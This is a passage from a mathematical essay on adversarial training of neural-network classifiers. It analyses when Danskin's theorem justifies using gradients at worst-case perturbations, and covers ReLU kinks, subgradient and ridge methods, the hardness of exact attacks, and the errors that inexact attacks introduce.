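| PGD, with normalized gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |

DDi appeared to triple the classifier's robustness, but nearly all of the gain vanished when the attacker adjusted the temperature. The same happened with PGD training. Rescaling the gradients in standard training, without adversarial examples, produced most of the same apparent gain. Attacks on text differ a lot from small changes to pixels, so the CIFAR-10 result may well be sound. But a weaker attack can make measured robustness rise more steeply, just as a better descent direction can, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* found the first of these causes in a classifier trained with DDi.

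Neither experiment gives much reason to replace standard adversarial training, and even Cevher's own slides say that "the lack of descent does not seem to matter" in practice. Many papers have continued to use the gradient at one perturbation. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) calls Danskin's theorem the theoretical foundation of adversarial training. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025), which trains forecasting models to cope with missing data, is more careful. It notes that the theorem applies to a unique optimum, which the attack may not find, but uses the gradient anyway because it tends to be useful.

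### Exact ties are rare

Under Danskin's conditions, the corollary still holds at almost every θ, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume, like a line in a plane. The conditions make φ locally Lipschitz, and a theorem Hans Rademacher proved in 1919 implies that such functions have a gradient almost everywhere. Wherever φ has a gradient, every maximizer gives that same gradient, so the corollary is true there. In the two-parameter example, it fails only on the line θ₁ = 0, and a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of lying on that line. Huang and colleagues made a similar argument in 2015.

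By this reply, the corollary holds at almost every point, but a descent direction guarantees that φ decreases only if the step is short enough. At θ = (0.01, 0), just to one side of the kink, the only maximizer is δ = 1, the gradient of φ is (10, 1), and the corollary holds. However, a gradient descent step with step size 0.1 leads to (−0.99, −0.1) and raises φ from 0.1 to 9.8.

The step crossed the kink and went far up the other side. From the same starting point, φ falls only if the step size is below about 0.002, and from θ₁ = 0.0001 it would have to be below about 0.00002. A step size of 0.1 raises φ from every θ with |θ₁| below 0.495, so although the kink has no volume, the region where this step fails is a strip almost one unit wide. The loss g with δ held fixed does not reveal this problem, because it is linear in θ and a step of any size against its gradient would lower it.

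DDi does not solve this problem if it uses only exact maximizers. At (0.01, 0), every successful run of the attack returns δ = 1, so DDi takes the same step as ordinary training. To solve the problem, it would also have to include δ = −1, whose loss of −0.1 is 0.2 below the maximum. The shortest average of the gradients is then (0, 1), and a step of size 0.1 lowers φ from 0.1 to 0. In practice, combining perturbations is most useful when it also includes those that are about to become the worst.

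Real networks seem to have many perturbations that are about equally bad. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, the final losses were close together, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box would be, and their directions from the original image were close to perpendicular. On the line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle. Cevher showed a similar plot in the Warwick talk on Robey and colleagues' work, under the heading that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. These experiments found many separate peaks of similar height rather than exact ties, but a small change in θ can be enough to change which peak is highest.

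Training also tends to move towards kinks, because minima often lie on them, as in the two-cities problem and for (θ − δ)². Another example is linear regression with one data point, x = 1 and y = 1, and an attacker who can move x by up to ε. The worst-case squared error of the prediction βx is then (|1 − β| + ε|β|)². If ε = 1.5, its slope is −5 just to the left of β = 0 and +1 just to the right, so the minimum is at the kink. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) uses Bertsekas's convex version of Danskin's theorem to compute the whole subdifferential at β = 0 for the general problem.

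Near such a minimum, the gradient at the worst perturbation does not shrink towards zero, so gradient descent with a fixed step size never settles. For example, on φ(θ) = |θ|, a run that starts at θ = 0.53 and takes steps of 0.1 reaches 0.03 after five steps, then alternates between −0.07 and 0.03 forever. The run never lands on the kink, and the corollary holds at every point it visits, but once it alternates, every second step raises φ. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses updates that cross a kink like this in adversarial logistic regression.

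### Converging without descending

The subgradient method can reach the minimum of a convex function even if many of its steps raise the function. Mathematicians have known this since the 1960s, when Naum Shor and others developed the method. It is the same as gradient descent, except that at a kink it may use any subgradient. When g is convex in θ, its gradient with respect to θ at any maximizer is a subgradient of φ, so adversarial training with an exact attack is a subgradient method. Its progress is measured by the distance from θ to a minimizer.

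Let θ* be a minimizer of φ, let v be a subgradient at θ, and take the step θ₊ = θ − ηv. Expanding the square gives

‖θ₊ − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η v·(θ − θ*) + η²‖v‖².

The definition of a subgradient says that φ(θ*) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ* − θ), so v·(θ − θ*) is at least φ(θ) − φ(θ*). Therefore

‖θ₊ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ*)) + η²‖v‖².

The middle term reduces the distance by an amount proportional to η, and the last term increases it by an amount proportional to η². For small η the reduction is larger, so θ moves closer to θ* whichever subgradient the method used. The argument does not require φ(θ₊) to be below φ(θ).

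Here is how that works for φ(θ) = 10|θ₁| + |θ₂|, which is the worst-case loss when g(θ, δ) = 10θ₁δ₁ + θ₂δ₂ and both coordinates of δ lie between −1 and 1. The minimizer is (0, 0). Start at (0, 5), use steps of size 0.04, and suppose the attack returns δ₁ = 1 whenever there is a tie:

| Step | θ | φ(θ) | Distance to the minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | (−0.4, 4.96) | 8.96 | 4.976 |
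| 2 | (0, 4.92) | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 3 | (−0.4, 4.88) | 8.88 | 4.896 |
| 4 | (0, 4.84) | 4.84 | 4.84 |

Every other step raises φ sharply, but every step reduces the distance. The large movements in θ₁ cancel in pairs, while the small ones in θ₂ accumulate. The shortest-vector direction is (0, −1) at all points with θ₁ = 0. Following it would have taken θ from (0, 5) to (0, 4.84) in four steps of the same size, with φ falling at every step. Both methods end up in the same place, and the subgradient method needed only one maximizer per step.

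Requiring every step to lower φ can even make matters worse. The earlier example, φ(θ) = 10|θ₁| + θ₂, falls without limit as θ₂ decreases. Suppose a method starts at (0.01, 0) and always chooses the step size that lowers φ the most. Its first step has size 0.001 and lands on the kink at (0, −0.001). If the attack returns δ = 1 there, every step against the resulting gradient raises φ, so the method stops at a point that is not a minimum. An ordinary subgradient method would take the step anyway and continue. An algorithm can therefore reach a kink even though a random starting point has zero probability of being on one.

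With a fixed step size, the subgradient method stops making guaranteed progress once it is close to the minimum. In the last table, the two competing terms balance when φ is about 2.02, and below that value a step may increase the distance. The remedy is to shrink the steps. Adding up the inequality over T steps of size η gives

(the lowest φ reached) − φ(θ*) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

where R is the initial distance to θ* and no subgradient is longer than G. The best choice of η is R/(G√T), which makes the bound RG/√T. For the example, R = 5 and G is about 10.05, so the bound guarantees a value within 0.5 of the minimum after 10,100 steps. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. If T is not known in advance, step sizes proportional to 1/k at step k also work, because their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

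The bound applies to the best θ found during the run. The loss may have risen by the last step, so implementations usually keep the best θ so far or an average of recent ones. The subgradients must also be accurate. *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors* (2025) proves that the classical method can perform arbitrarily badly when an adversary corrupts the subgradients.

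This argument justifies adversarial training of a linear classifier without relying on Corollary A.2. With an exact attack and shrinking steps, training approaches the smallest worst-case loss whenever a minimizer exists, even if several perturbations are equally bad. The argument fails for a deep network because the inequality v·(θ − θ*) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ*) relies on convexity. Without that inequality, the gradient at a maximizer may point away from every minimizer, and a step that raises φ may not bring θ closer to any of them.

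## ReLU networks and the derivative that may not exist

Ties between maximizers are a problem even when the loss is smooth in θ, and in most image classifiers it is not smooth because of two common components, ReLU units and max pooling. A ReLU unit outputs max(u, 0), where the pre-activation u is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus an adjustable constant called the bias. The output's slope is 0 for negative u and 1 for positive u, and the derivative does not exist at u = 0. For example, a unit with input 2, weight θ and bias −1 outputs ReLU(2θ − 1), whose slope in θ jumps from 0 to 2 at θ = 0.5. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, often 2 by 2, and has a kink wherever two values tie for largest. Danskin's theorem requires a gradient in θ that exists everywhere and varies continuously, so either component is enough to violate its conditions.

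Mądry and colleagues used both ReLU and max pooling and acknowledged the problem. They argued that the points where the gradient jumps have measure zero (no volume), so in practice "we will never encounter the problematic points". *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) also acknowledges that the theorem's assumptions fail for these components. It instead cites studies showing that the loss of networks with a great many parameters is "semi-smooth", a weaker property.

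### Who chooses the point?

The reply that kinks have measure zero is correct when the perturbation δ is fixed, because g is then locally Lipschitz in θ and, by Rademacher's theorem, has a gradient at almost every θ. A δ drawn at random from the box, independently of θ, would also almost never land on a kink.

But the attack chooses δ for the current θ to make the loss large, so δ can land in a set of measure zero every time. For example, the worst perturbation for a linear classifier with no zero weights is always at a corner of the box, and the corners have measure zero.

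The reply also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, and a large network evaluates millions of ReLUs per batch, so some pre-activations come out as exactly zero. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) varied the value that software uses for the slope of ReLU at zero. At the usual 32-bit precision, this choice changed the computed gradients considerably about half the time, although in theory it should hardly matter.

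### A corner of the box or a kink

The geometry of ReLU networks gives a stronger reason to expect kinks. For fixed θ, the ReLU boundaries, where some unit's pre-activation is zero, divide the box into finitely many regions. Within a region, each unit is either always on or always off, so the label scores are affine in δ. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and a convex function of affine functions is convex, so the loss is convex in δ on each region.

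Each region is a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at one or more of the corners. So at least one worst perturbation over the whole box is a corner of a region, and if the worst perturbation is unique, it is a corner.

A region can have corners that are not corners of the box. In n dimensions, at least n flat faces meet at each corner of a polytope. Each face of a region lies either on a side of the box, where one coordinate is at its limit, or on a ReLU boundary. If δ is a corner of a region and k of its coordinates are strictly inside their limits, only n − k of the faces can lie on sides of the box, so at least k ReLU boundaries must pass through δ. On CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, a unique worst perturbation with 30 coordinates strictly inside their limits lies on at least 30 ReLU boundaries.

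At such a point g generally has no gradient in θ. If a unit's pre-activation is exactly zero, raising its bias slightly turns the unit on, while lowering it leaves the unit off. The slope of the loss in that bias therefore jumps from zero to the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output, unless that rate is also zero. The derivation also covers max pooling, where the boundaries are ties between values.

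An exact attack can choose a perturbation at a kink even in a network with only two ReLU units. Suppose the network's margin is ReLU(θ − δ) + ReLU(δ − θ), which equals |θ − δ|, and δ ranges over [−1, 1]. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e^(−|θ − δ|)). For θ strictly between −1 and 1, the loss is convex on each side of δ = θ and rises towards that point, so the only worst perturbation is δ = θ, where both pre-activations are zero. In the square of all pairs (θ, δ), the kinks form the diagonal, which has zero area, but an exact attack chooses a point on it for every θ in the interval.

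### When the reply survives

If the worst perturbation is a corner of the box, no ReLU boundary has to pass through it, and the measure-zero argument can be repaired. The box for a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners. For each corner, the values of θ at which g has no gradient form a set of measure zero, and the union of these finitely many sets also has measure zero. The worst-case loss φ also has a gradient at almost every θ, because it is locally Lipschitz. So at almost every θ, φ has a gradient and g has one at every corner. The short proof of the envelope theorem then shows that the two gradients are equal at any corner that is a maximizer.

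The same reasoning works for any finite set of perturbations. It does not work for a Euclidean ball, which has no corners.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that PGD, run until convergence on CIFAR-10, produced perturbations that were mostly at corners of the box, and that results on ImageNet were similar. This gives some support to Mądry and colleagues' reply, but the repaired argument needs every coordinate to be at a limit. If 99% of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates were, about 31 would still lie strictly inside.

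Training also stops PGD well before convergence. The usual seven steps cannot cross the whole box. Even if every step moved a coordinate in the same direction, it would not reach the limit on that side if it started within 2/255 of the opposite limit. With a uniformly random start, one coordinate in eight starts that close, or about 384 per image.

These unfinished perturbations are not exact maximizers, so they need not lie on a kink. PGD's fixed steps usually jump over an interior kink rather than landing on it, so Mądry and colleagues may be largely right that training avoids the problematic points. However, the gradient just beside a kink can differ greatly from the gradient of φ.

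### A flat worst-case loss with steep gradients

Let g(θ, δ) = 1 − |θ − δ| with S = [−1, 1], a simpler version of the two-unit network. For any θ in S, the attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which gives a loss of 1. The worst-case loss φ is therefore constant on S, and its slope strictly inside S is zero. At θ = 0.3, the perturbations near the maximizer give:

| δ | Loss | Slope of g in θ | Slope of φ |
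|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.99 | +1 | 0 |

An attack that misses the maximizer by 0.01 reaches 99% of the worst-case loss, but the slope there is +1 or −1, while the slope of φ is 0. If the attack returns δ = 0.31 and training takes a step of size 0.1, θ moves from 0.3 to 0.2. The loss at that δ falls from 0.99 to 0.89, but φ is still 1. This problem doesn't occur when θ is outside S. At θ = 1.5, for example, the worst perturbation is the endpoint δ = 1, where g is smooth in θ and has slope −1, the same as φ.

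Adding 0.1θ to the loss makes the error harmful. The slope of φ is then 0.1, so θ should decrease. The slope of g is 1.1 at δ = 0.31 but −0.9 at δ = 0.29, and a step based on −0.9 increases θ and raises φ. If the attack overshot and undershot equally often, the two slopes would average to the correct 0.1, but PGD does not ensure that.

Directional derivatives may offer a way around the missing gradient, since they exist even at kinks. *MMA Training* (2018) points out that, for a fixed input, a ReLU network's output is a polynomial in θ on each of finitely many pieces. A short enough move in any direction stays within one piece, so the one-sided derivative exists. The paper then applies a version of Danskin's theorem by Yu (2012), which also requires certain continuity conditions. Without such conditions, Danskin's formula can fail. For example, with δ held at the maximizer, the loss 1 − |θ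 − δ| falls at a rate of 1 whichever way θ moves, so the formula would give φ'(θ, h) = −1 in both directions, when the true value is 0.

The size of the jump at a kink also matters. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) bounds how much the gradient in θ can change when the input moves. For a smooth loss the bound is proportional to the distance moved, but for ReLU networks it includes an added constant for the jump. In the example that constant is 2, because the slopes on the two sides of the kink differ by 2 however close the perturbations are. The paper calls this effect "gradient scattering" and argues that adversarial training makes it worse. After a small change in θ, the worst perturbation may be elsewhere in the box, up to 2ε away in each coordinate, which can change the gradient further. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025)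 reaches a similar conclusion with the same kind of constants.

A smooth activation function removes the jump in the derivative. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) conjectures that ReLU's kink is especially harmful in adversarial training, where the attack also relies on gradients. It approximates ReLU(u) by (1/10) · log(1 + e^(10u)), a softplus with a sharper bend. If this function replaces both ReLUs in 1 − ReLU(θ − δ) − ReLU(δ − θ), an attack that misses by 0.01 gives a slope of about 0.05 instead of 1. The attack must be accurate for this to help much, since a miss of 0.2 still gives a slope of 0.76. The networks in which Latorre and colleagues' method, DDi, did best also had smooth activations.

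### What backpropagation returns at a kink

Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network. When a pre-activation is exactly zero, ReLU has no derivative, so the software substitutes a fixed value, usually 0. Baumgärtner and Bethke (2024) found that PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0 for the slope of the absolute value at zero, while JAX uses 1 (*Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation*).

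The computed derivative can therefore depend on how a programmer writes the function. At δ = θ, backpropagation gives 1 − ReLU(θ − δ) − ReLU(δ − θ) a slope of 0 in θ. It gives the equivalent expression 1 + (θ − δ) − 2·ReLU(θ − δ) a slope of 1. Writing the same function as 1 − |θ − δ| in JAX gives −1.

All three answers belong to the Clarke subdifferential, which Francis Clarke introduced in 1975 as a substitute for the gradient of a locally Lipschitz function. This set is the convex hull of the limits of nearby gradients. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke subdifferential is the interval [0, 1]. For both |u| and −|u| at zero, it is [−1, 1]. The Clarke subdifferential contains 0 at every local minimum and every local maximum, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

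Backpropagation can also return values outside the Clarke subdifferential, because the chain rule for ordinary gradients does not hold in general for Clarke subdifferentials. For example, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 0 at u = 0 if it uses 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero. Checking for such errors is also hard. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU program is differentiable at a given point is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for deciding this.

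To describe what backpropagation does compute, Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, introduced conservative gradients, also called conservative fields. A conservative gradient D of a function f assigns a nonempty set of vectors D(θ) to every θ. The sets must be bounded near each point, and limits of their vectors must belong to the set at the limit point. The main requirement is that along every absolutely continuous curve θ(t), a class that includes all smooth curves,

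the rate of change of f(θ(t)) = v · θ'(t) for every v in D(θ(t)), at almost every time t.

Adding up these rates along a path recovers the change in f, as with an ordinary gradient. The faulty slope of ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) satisfies this condition. Let D(u) = {1} when u is not zero, and D(0) = {0, 1}. A curve moving through zero is there only for an instant, and a curve resting at zero has zero velocity, so the wrong value, 0, does not affect the total.

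Bolte and Pauwels proved that a conservative gradient contains only the true gradient at almost every point. They also showed that its convex hull contains the Clarke subdifferential, so it contains 0 at every local minimum. For practically all functions used in machine learning, the output of backpropagation belongs to a conservative gradient.

Baumgärtner and Bethke proved that backpropagation returns a true Clarke subgradient of the loss on a single example if the ReLU network is dense, meaning that every unit in a layer has its own weights for all the outputs of the previous layer. Because the units have their own parameters, their kinks can move independently, unlike those of the two ReLUs in the faulty example, which switch at the same value of u.

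This result applies to g with the input fixed, but adversarial training needs the slope of φ. At the maximizer in the flat example, every number from −1 to 1 is a Clarke subgradient of g in θ, but the slope of φ is 0. Clarke's envelope formula says that the subdifferential of φ lies inside the convex hull of the subdifferentials of g in θ at all the maximizers. The two sets are equal if g is convex in θ, or more generally if its kinks point downwards like that of |u|. But the kinks at worst-case perturbations tend to point upwards, like that of −|u|, because an attacker looks for peaks.

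### Choosing the right subgradient

Pauwels (2023), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, showed how to select suitable values by treating g as a function of θ and δ together. Each update of the ridge method has three steps:

1. Find an exact global maximizer δ for the current θ.
2. In the Clarke subdifferential of g with respect to both variables, find a pair (u, 0), in which the part for δ is zero.
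3. Move θ to θ − αu, where α is the step size.

In the flat example, the gradient in (θ, δ) is (1, −1) on one side of the kink and (−1, 1) on the other. The joint subdifferential is the line segment between these two points, and the only point on it with a δ-component of zero is (0, 0). The method therefore finds u = 0, the correct slope. With the extra term 0.1θ, the gradients are (1.1, −1) and (−0.9, 1). The only point between them with a δ-component of zero is their midpoint, (0.1, 0), so the method finds u = 0.1, which is also the correct slope.

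DDi would get this case wrong. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients in θ, so if it had found perturbations on both sides of the kink, it could average 1.1 and −0.9 to zero and would then stop, although φ could still fall. The ridge method instead chooses the weights that cancel the gradient in δ. Ordinary adversarial training uses a single gradient in θ and ignores the gradient in δ.

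The zero in the pair matters because a maximizer δ moves as θ moves along a curve. By the chain rule, φ then changes at the rate u · θ' + v · δ', where (u, v) is a joint subgradient. If v = 0, the second term vanishes however fast δ moves. In Danskin's setting, the optimality condition makes this term vanish automatically, but at a kink the algorithm has to choose a subgradient that makes it vanish.

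Pauwels proved a convergence theorem for this method. It assumes that

- g is locally Lipschitz and definable;
- every attack finds an exact global maximizer, and the maximizers stay in a bounded region when θ does;
- the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum;
- the sequence of θ values stays bounded.

Roughly, definable functions are built in finitely many steps from standard pieces such as polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and maxima. The sine function on the whole real line is not definable, because it crosses zero infinitely often. ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss are definable. Pauwels lets δ range over all of space, but the theorem also covers a box if one extends the loss beyond the box and subtracts the distance from the box, which leaves the maximizers unchanged.

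Under these assumptions, the worst-case loss converges, and every point θ̄ that the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to satisfies

The convex hull of all vectors u such that, for some maximizer δ at θ̄, (u, 0) is a joint subgradient of g at (θ̄, δ) contains 0.

The proof shows that this convex hull is a conservative gradient of φ. This can fail for Lipschitz functions, even ones that have conservative gradients. Pauwels's counterexample starts with a fractal set C in the unit square. Each stage of its construction replaces every square with four copies a quarter as wide, placed so that every vertical line through the original square still meets the set. The loss is θ minus twice the distance from (θ, δ) to C. For every θ between 0 and 1, the attacker can choose δ so that (θ, δ) lies in C, so φ(θ) = θ, with slope 1. But C is so jagged that at each of its points, the loss's generalized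 gradient contains (u, 0) for every u from −1 to 3. The method may therefore choose u = 0 at every θ and never move, even though the maximizer is unique for all but countably many θ.

Definable functions avoid this failure, but the condition the theorem guarantees is still weak. Every local minimum of φ satisfies it, and so can a local maximum. Even a point where φ has a nonzero slope can satisfy it. Adapting another of Pauwels's examples, let

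g(θ, δ) = −δ|θ| + min(0, δ) + θ/2, with S = [−1, 1].

For θ between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss φ is θ/2. At θ = 0, every δ from 0 to 1 is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 0.5, the slope of g in θ is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, while the slope in δ is 0. The pair (0, 0) is therefore a joint subgradient, so θ = 0 satisfies the condition even though φ decreases as θ moves left from 0. Such false solutions are rare, because outside a set of measure zero the only possible u is the gradient of φ. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and Pauwels describes the results as only qualitative.

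### Random images and finitely many pieces

Pauwels's theorem does not cover updates based on a random image or batch. Traoré (2026) analysed random updates in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, for averages of continuous functions that consist of finitely many smooth pieces. At each step, the method picks one function in the average at random and uses the gradient of the piece assigned to the current point. This gradient can lie outside the Clarke subdifferential. For example, one can write |u| as −u for negative u, u for positive u, and 2u at u = 0. The assigned gradient at zero is 2, which is outside the Clarke subdifferential [−1, 1].

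Traoré proved that these gradients nevertheless belong to a conservative field. If the step size at step k shrinks faster than 1/log k and the step sizes sum to infinity, then with probability 1, bounded runs approach points where the convex hull of the field contains 0. For almost every starting point and almost every rescaling of the step sizes, the limit points satisfy the stronger condition that the Clarke subdifferential contains 0. This second result requires the boundaries between pieces to have measure zero, as they do for ReLU networks.

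The measure-zero argument in the second result is valid because neither the starting point nor the scale of the steps depends on where the kinks are. Almost every choice therefore avoids the kinks throughout training.

It also applies to adversarial training if the attacker may use only the corners of the box. The worst-case loss on each image is then the maximum of finitely many piecewise smooth functions, so it is piecewise smooth too. At a worst corner, the gradient of g with δ fixed is the gradient of the current piece of φ, as Traoré's method requires. This can fail at interior maximizers. In the flat example, the piece of φ between −1 and 1 is the constant 1, whose gradient is 0, while g with δ fixed at the maximizer has slopes of 1 and −1 on the two sides of the kink. Even when all the maximizers are corners, the guarantee holds only if the attack finds the worst of the 2^3072 corners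 at every step.

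## Perturbations that are only approximately the worst

Danskin's theorem expresses the slope of the worst-case loss φ through exact maximizers, but an attack on a deep network may well not find them. If the attack returns a perturbation δ̂ whose loss is within τ of φ(θ), then δ̂ is a τ-approximate maximizer. Under some assumptions, a small τ is enough for training to make progress, but without them the gradient at δ̂ can point in the wrong direction even when δ̂ is nearly the worst perturbation.

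### Why attacks miss the maximum

Finding the worst perturbation of an input to a ReLU network is NP-hard. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the closely related problem of deciding whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. They proved it NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

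Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a translation that directly concerns the maximum over a box. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLU units for each clause. The clause "a or b or c" adds this amount to the output:

(2/3) · [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3).

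Each clause adds 0 to the output if its three inputs are all 0, and exactly 1/3 if at least one is 1 and the rest are 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 give the attacker no advantage, because rounding them all to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the total output. With m clauses, the maximum is therefore m/3 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the output is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's, the loss rises with it, so an exact attack on the network would solve 3-SAT.

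Nearly worst perturbations are hard to find too. Distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses is also NP-hard. The maximum is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others, so an efficient attack that always got above 90% of the maximum would distinguish the two. Soltanalian proves that, under a standard conjecture, even when a little random noise is added to the weights, no exact method is fast on average over the noise for every network.

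*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving an upper bound on a single output is intractable in the worst case, even with one hidden layer. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also showed that, under another standard conjecture, no algorithm can do much better than checking all the regions on which the network is linear. For one layer of n hidden units and d inputs, that takes time of order n to the power d.

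All these results are about the hardest networks, and trained ones may be easier. Katz and colleagues used their own solver to prove several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units. But adversarial training uses much larger networks and needs a maximizer for every image at every update.

In practice, PGD misses some perturbations that would fool the network. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 50.0% of test images under seven PGD steps, the number used in training, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Seven steps therefore missed a successful perturbation on at least 4.2% of the images. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

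PGD can even get stuck at its starting point. Liang and colleagues consider the squared error of a single ReLU unit, g(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)², with S = [−1, 1]. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope in θ is 2. At δ = 0, the loss and its slopes in θ and δ are all zero, so PGD stays there and the update leaves θ unchanged. The same happens at every negative δ, so a uniformly random start fails half the time.

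### A small gap in loss, a large error in the gradient

The gap in that example is as large as it could be, but the gradient can be wrong even when the gap is tiny. Suppose S contains two perturbations, with losses θ and −θ − 0.01. (Adding a constant to both would make them positive without changing anything else.) At θ = 0 the first is the worst, and φ has slope 1. The second is only 0.01 below the maximum, but its slope is −1. If the attack returns the second, training increases θ, which increases φ.

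Replacing 0.01 by a millionth would leave both slopes as they are. No bound on the gradient error can therefore depend on τ alone.

The example does have a kink close by, at θ = −0.005, where the two losses cross. For smooth losses, a large error at a small gap always means that φ bends sharply nearby. To see why, suppose that when θ moves, the gradient of g with δ fixed changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved, and the gradient of φ by at most M times that distance. Let e be the gradient error, ∇θ g(θ, δ̂) − ∇φ(θ), and move θ a distance s in the direction of e. The loss at δ̂ starts at most τ below φ and gains at least s‖e‖ − (ℓ + M)s²/2 on it. It can never overtake φ, since φ is the maximum, so

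s‖e‖ ≤ τ + (ℓ + M)s²/2 for every s, and the best choice of s gives ‖e‖ ≤ √(2(ℓ + M)τ).

With ℓ + M = 2 and τ = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.02. At a kink in φ, M is infinite, so the bound gives no information. The same is true when g has kinks in θ. In the ReLU example 1 − |θ − δ|, φ is flat, but the slope of g in θ at nearly worst perturbations is 1 or −1.

### Shrinking the perturbation set

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that PGD finds only local maxima and address this in their appendix. If PGD stops at a local maximum δ̂, they consider a smaller set S′ inside S on which δ̂ is the global maximum, and apply Danskin's theorem to the maximum over S′. They conclude that the gradient at δ̂ gives a descent direction against an adversary confined to S′, and that if δ̂ fools the network, SGD will lower the loss at δ̂.

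That claim is correct, at least if δ̂ is the only maximizer in S′, but it concerns the maximum over S′ rather than φ. The maximum over S′ is a lower bound on φ, and lowering it need not lower φ. In the example with losses θ and −θ − 0.01, suppose the attack returns the second perturbation at θ = 0, so that S′ contains only that one. A descent step to θ = 0.1 lowers the maximum over S′ from −0.01 to −0.11 but raises φ from 0 to 0.1.

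One can always take S′ to be the single point δ̂, even when PGD has stopped short of a local maximum. The argument then shows only that a gradient step lowers the loss on a fixed input, which doesn't require Danskin's theorem.

S′ also changes from one update to the next, because it depends on where PGD stopped. Suppose two perturbations have losses θ and −θ, so that φ(θ) = |θ|, and training starts at θ = 0.05. The first perturbation is the worst there, and a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on its loss moves θ to −0.05. The second perturbation is then the worst, and the same step on its loss moves θ back to 0.05. Each step lowers the loss at the perturbation it uses from 0.05 to −0.05, but φ is still 0.05 after every step.

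Mądry and colleagues give a better justification, based on the attackers a network will actually face. Their PGD runs ended at such similar losses that they conjectured no attack based only on gradients would find much higher ones. They compared this with cryptography, which protects messages only against adversaries with limited computing power. On this view, what matters is the maximum over the perturbations a realistic attacker can find. But that set depends on θ, and Danskin's theorem requires a fixed S, so the theorem doesn't give the slope of this maximum either. The conjecture also depends on using a strong attack, since networks trained against FGSM were defenceless against PGD.

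### Convex losses tolerate inexact attacks

When g is convex in θ, an inexact attack does little harm. Let δ̂ be a τ-approximate maximizer at θ, and let v̂ = ∇θ g(θ, δ̂). Then for every u,

φ(u) ≥ g(u, δ̂) ≥ g(θ, δ̂) + v̂·(u − θ) ≥ φ(θ) − τ + v̂·(u − θ).

The first inequality holds because φ is a maximum, the second because g is convex, and the third because δ̂ is within τ of the worst. A vector v̂ with this property is a τ-subgradient of φ. In one dimension, it is the slope of a line that may pass up to τ below φ at the current θ but never goes above φ. The line −θ − 0.01 is an example, with τ = 0.01 at θ = 0.

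The proof that the subgradient method converges needs only one change. If θ* is a minimizer of φ and θ₊ = θ − ηv̂, then

‖θ₊ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ*) − τ) + η²‖v̂‖².

A short enough step therefore brings θ closer to θ* whenever φ(θ) is more than τ above its minimum. Adding this up over T steps gives

(the lowest φ reached) − φ(θ*) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + τ,

where R is again the initial distance to θ*, and G is a bound on the length of the vectors v̂. The bound for exact attacks had the same terms without the last, so the whole price of an inexact attack is τ. This agrees with the example in which the step went the wrong way. The minimum of φ there is −0.005, so φ(0) is only 0.005 above it, less than τ, and the inequality promises nothing.

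The guarantee requires a loss that is convex in θ, so it doesn't cover deep networks, which are the models that need inexact attacks. It does cover a linear classifier with perturbations in a box, but a simple formula gives the exact worst perturbation there, so τ is zero and the guarantee adds little.

### Smooth losses and weak convexity

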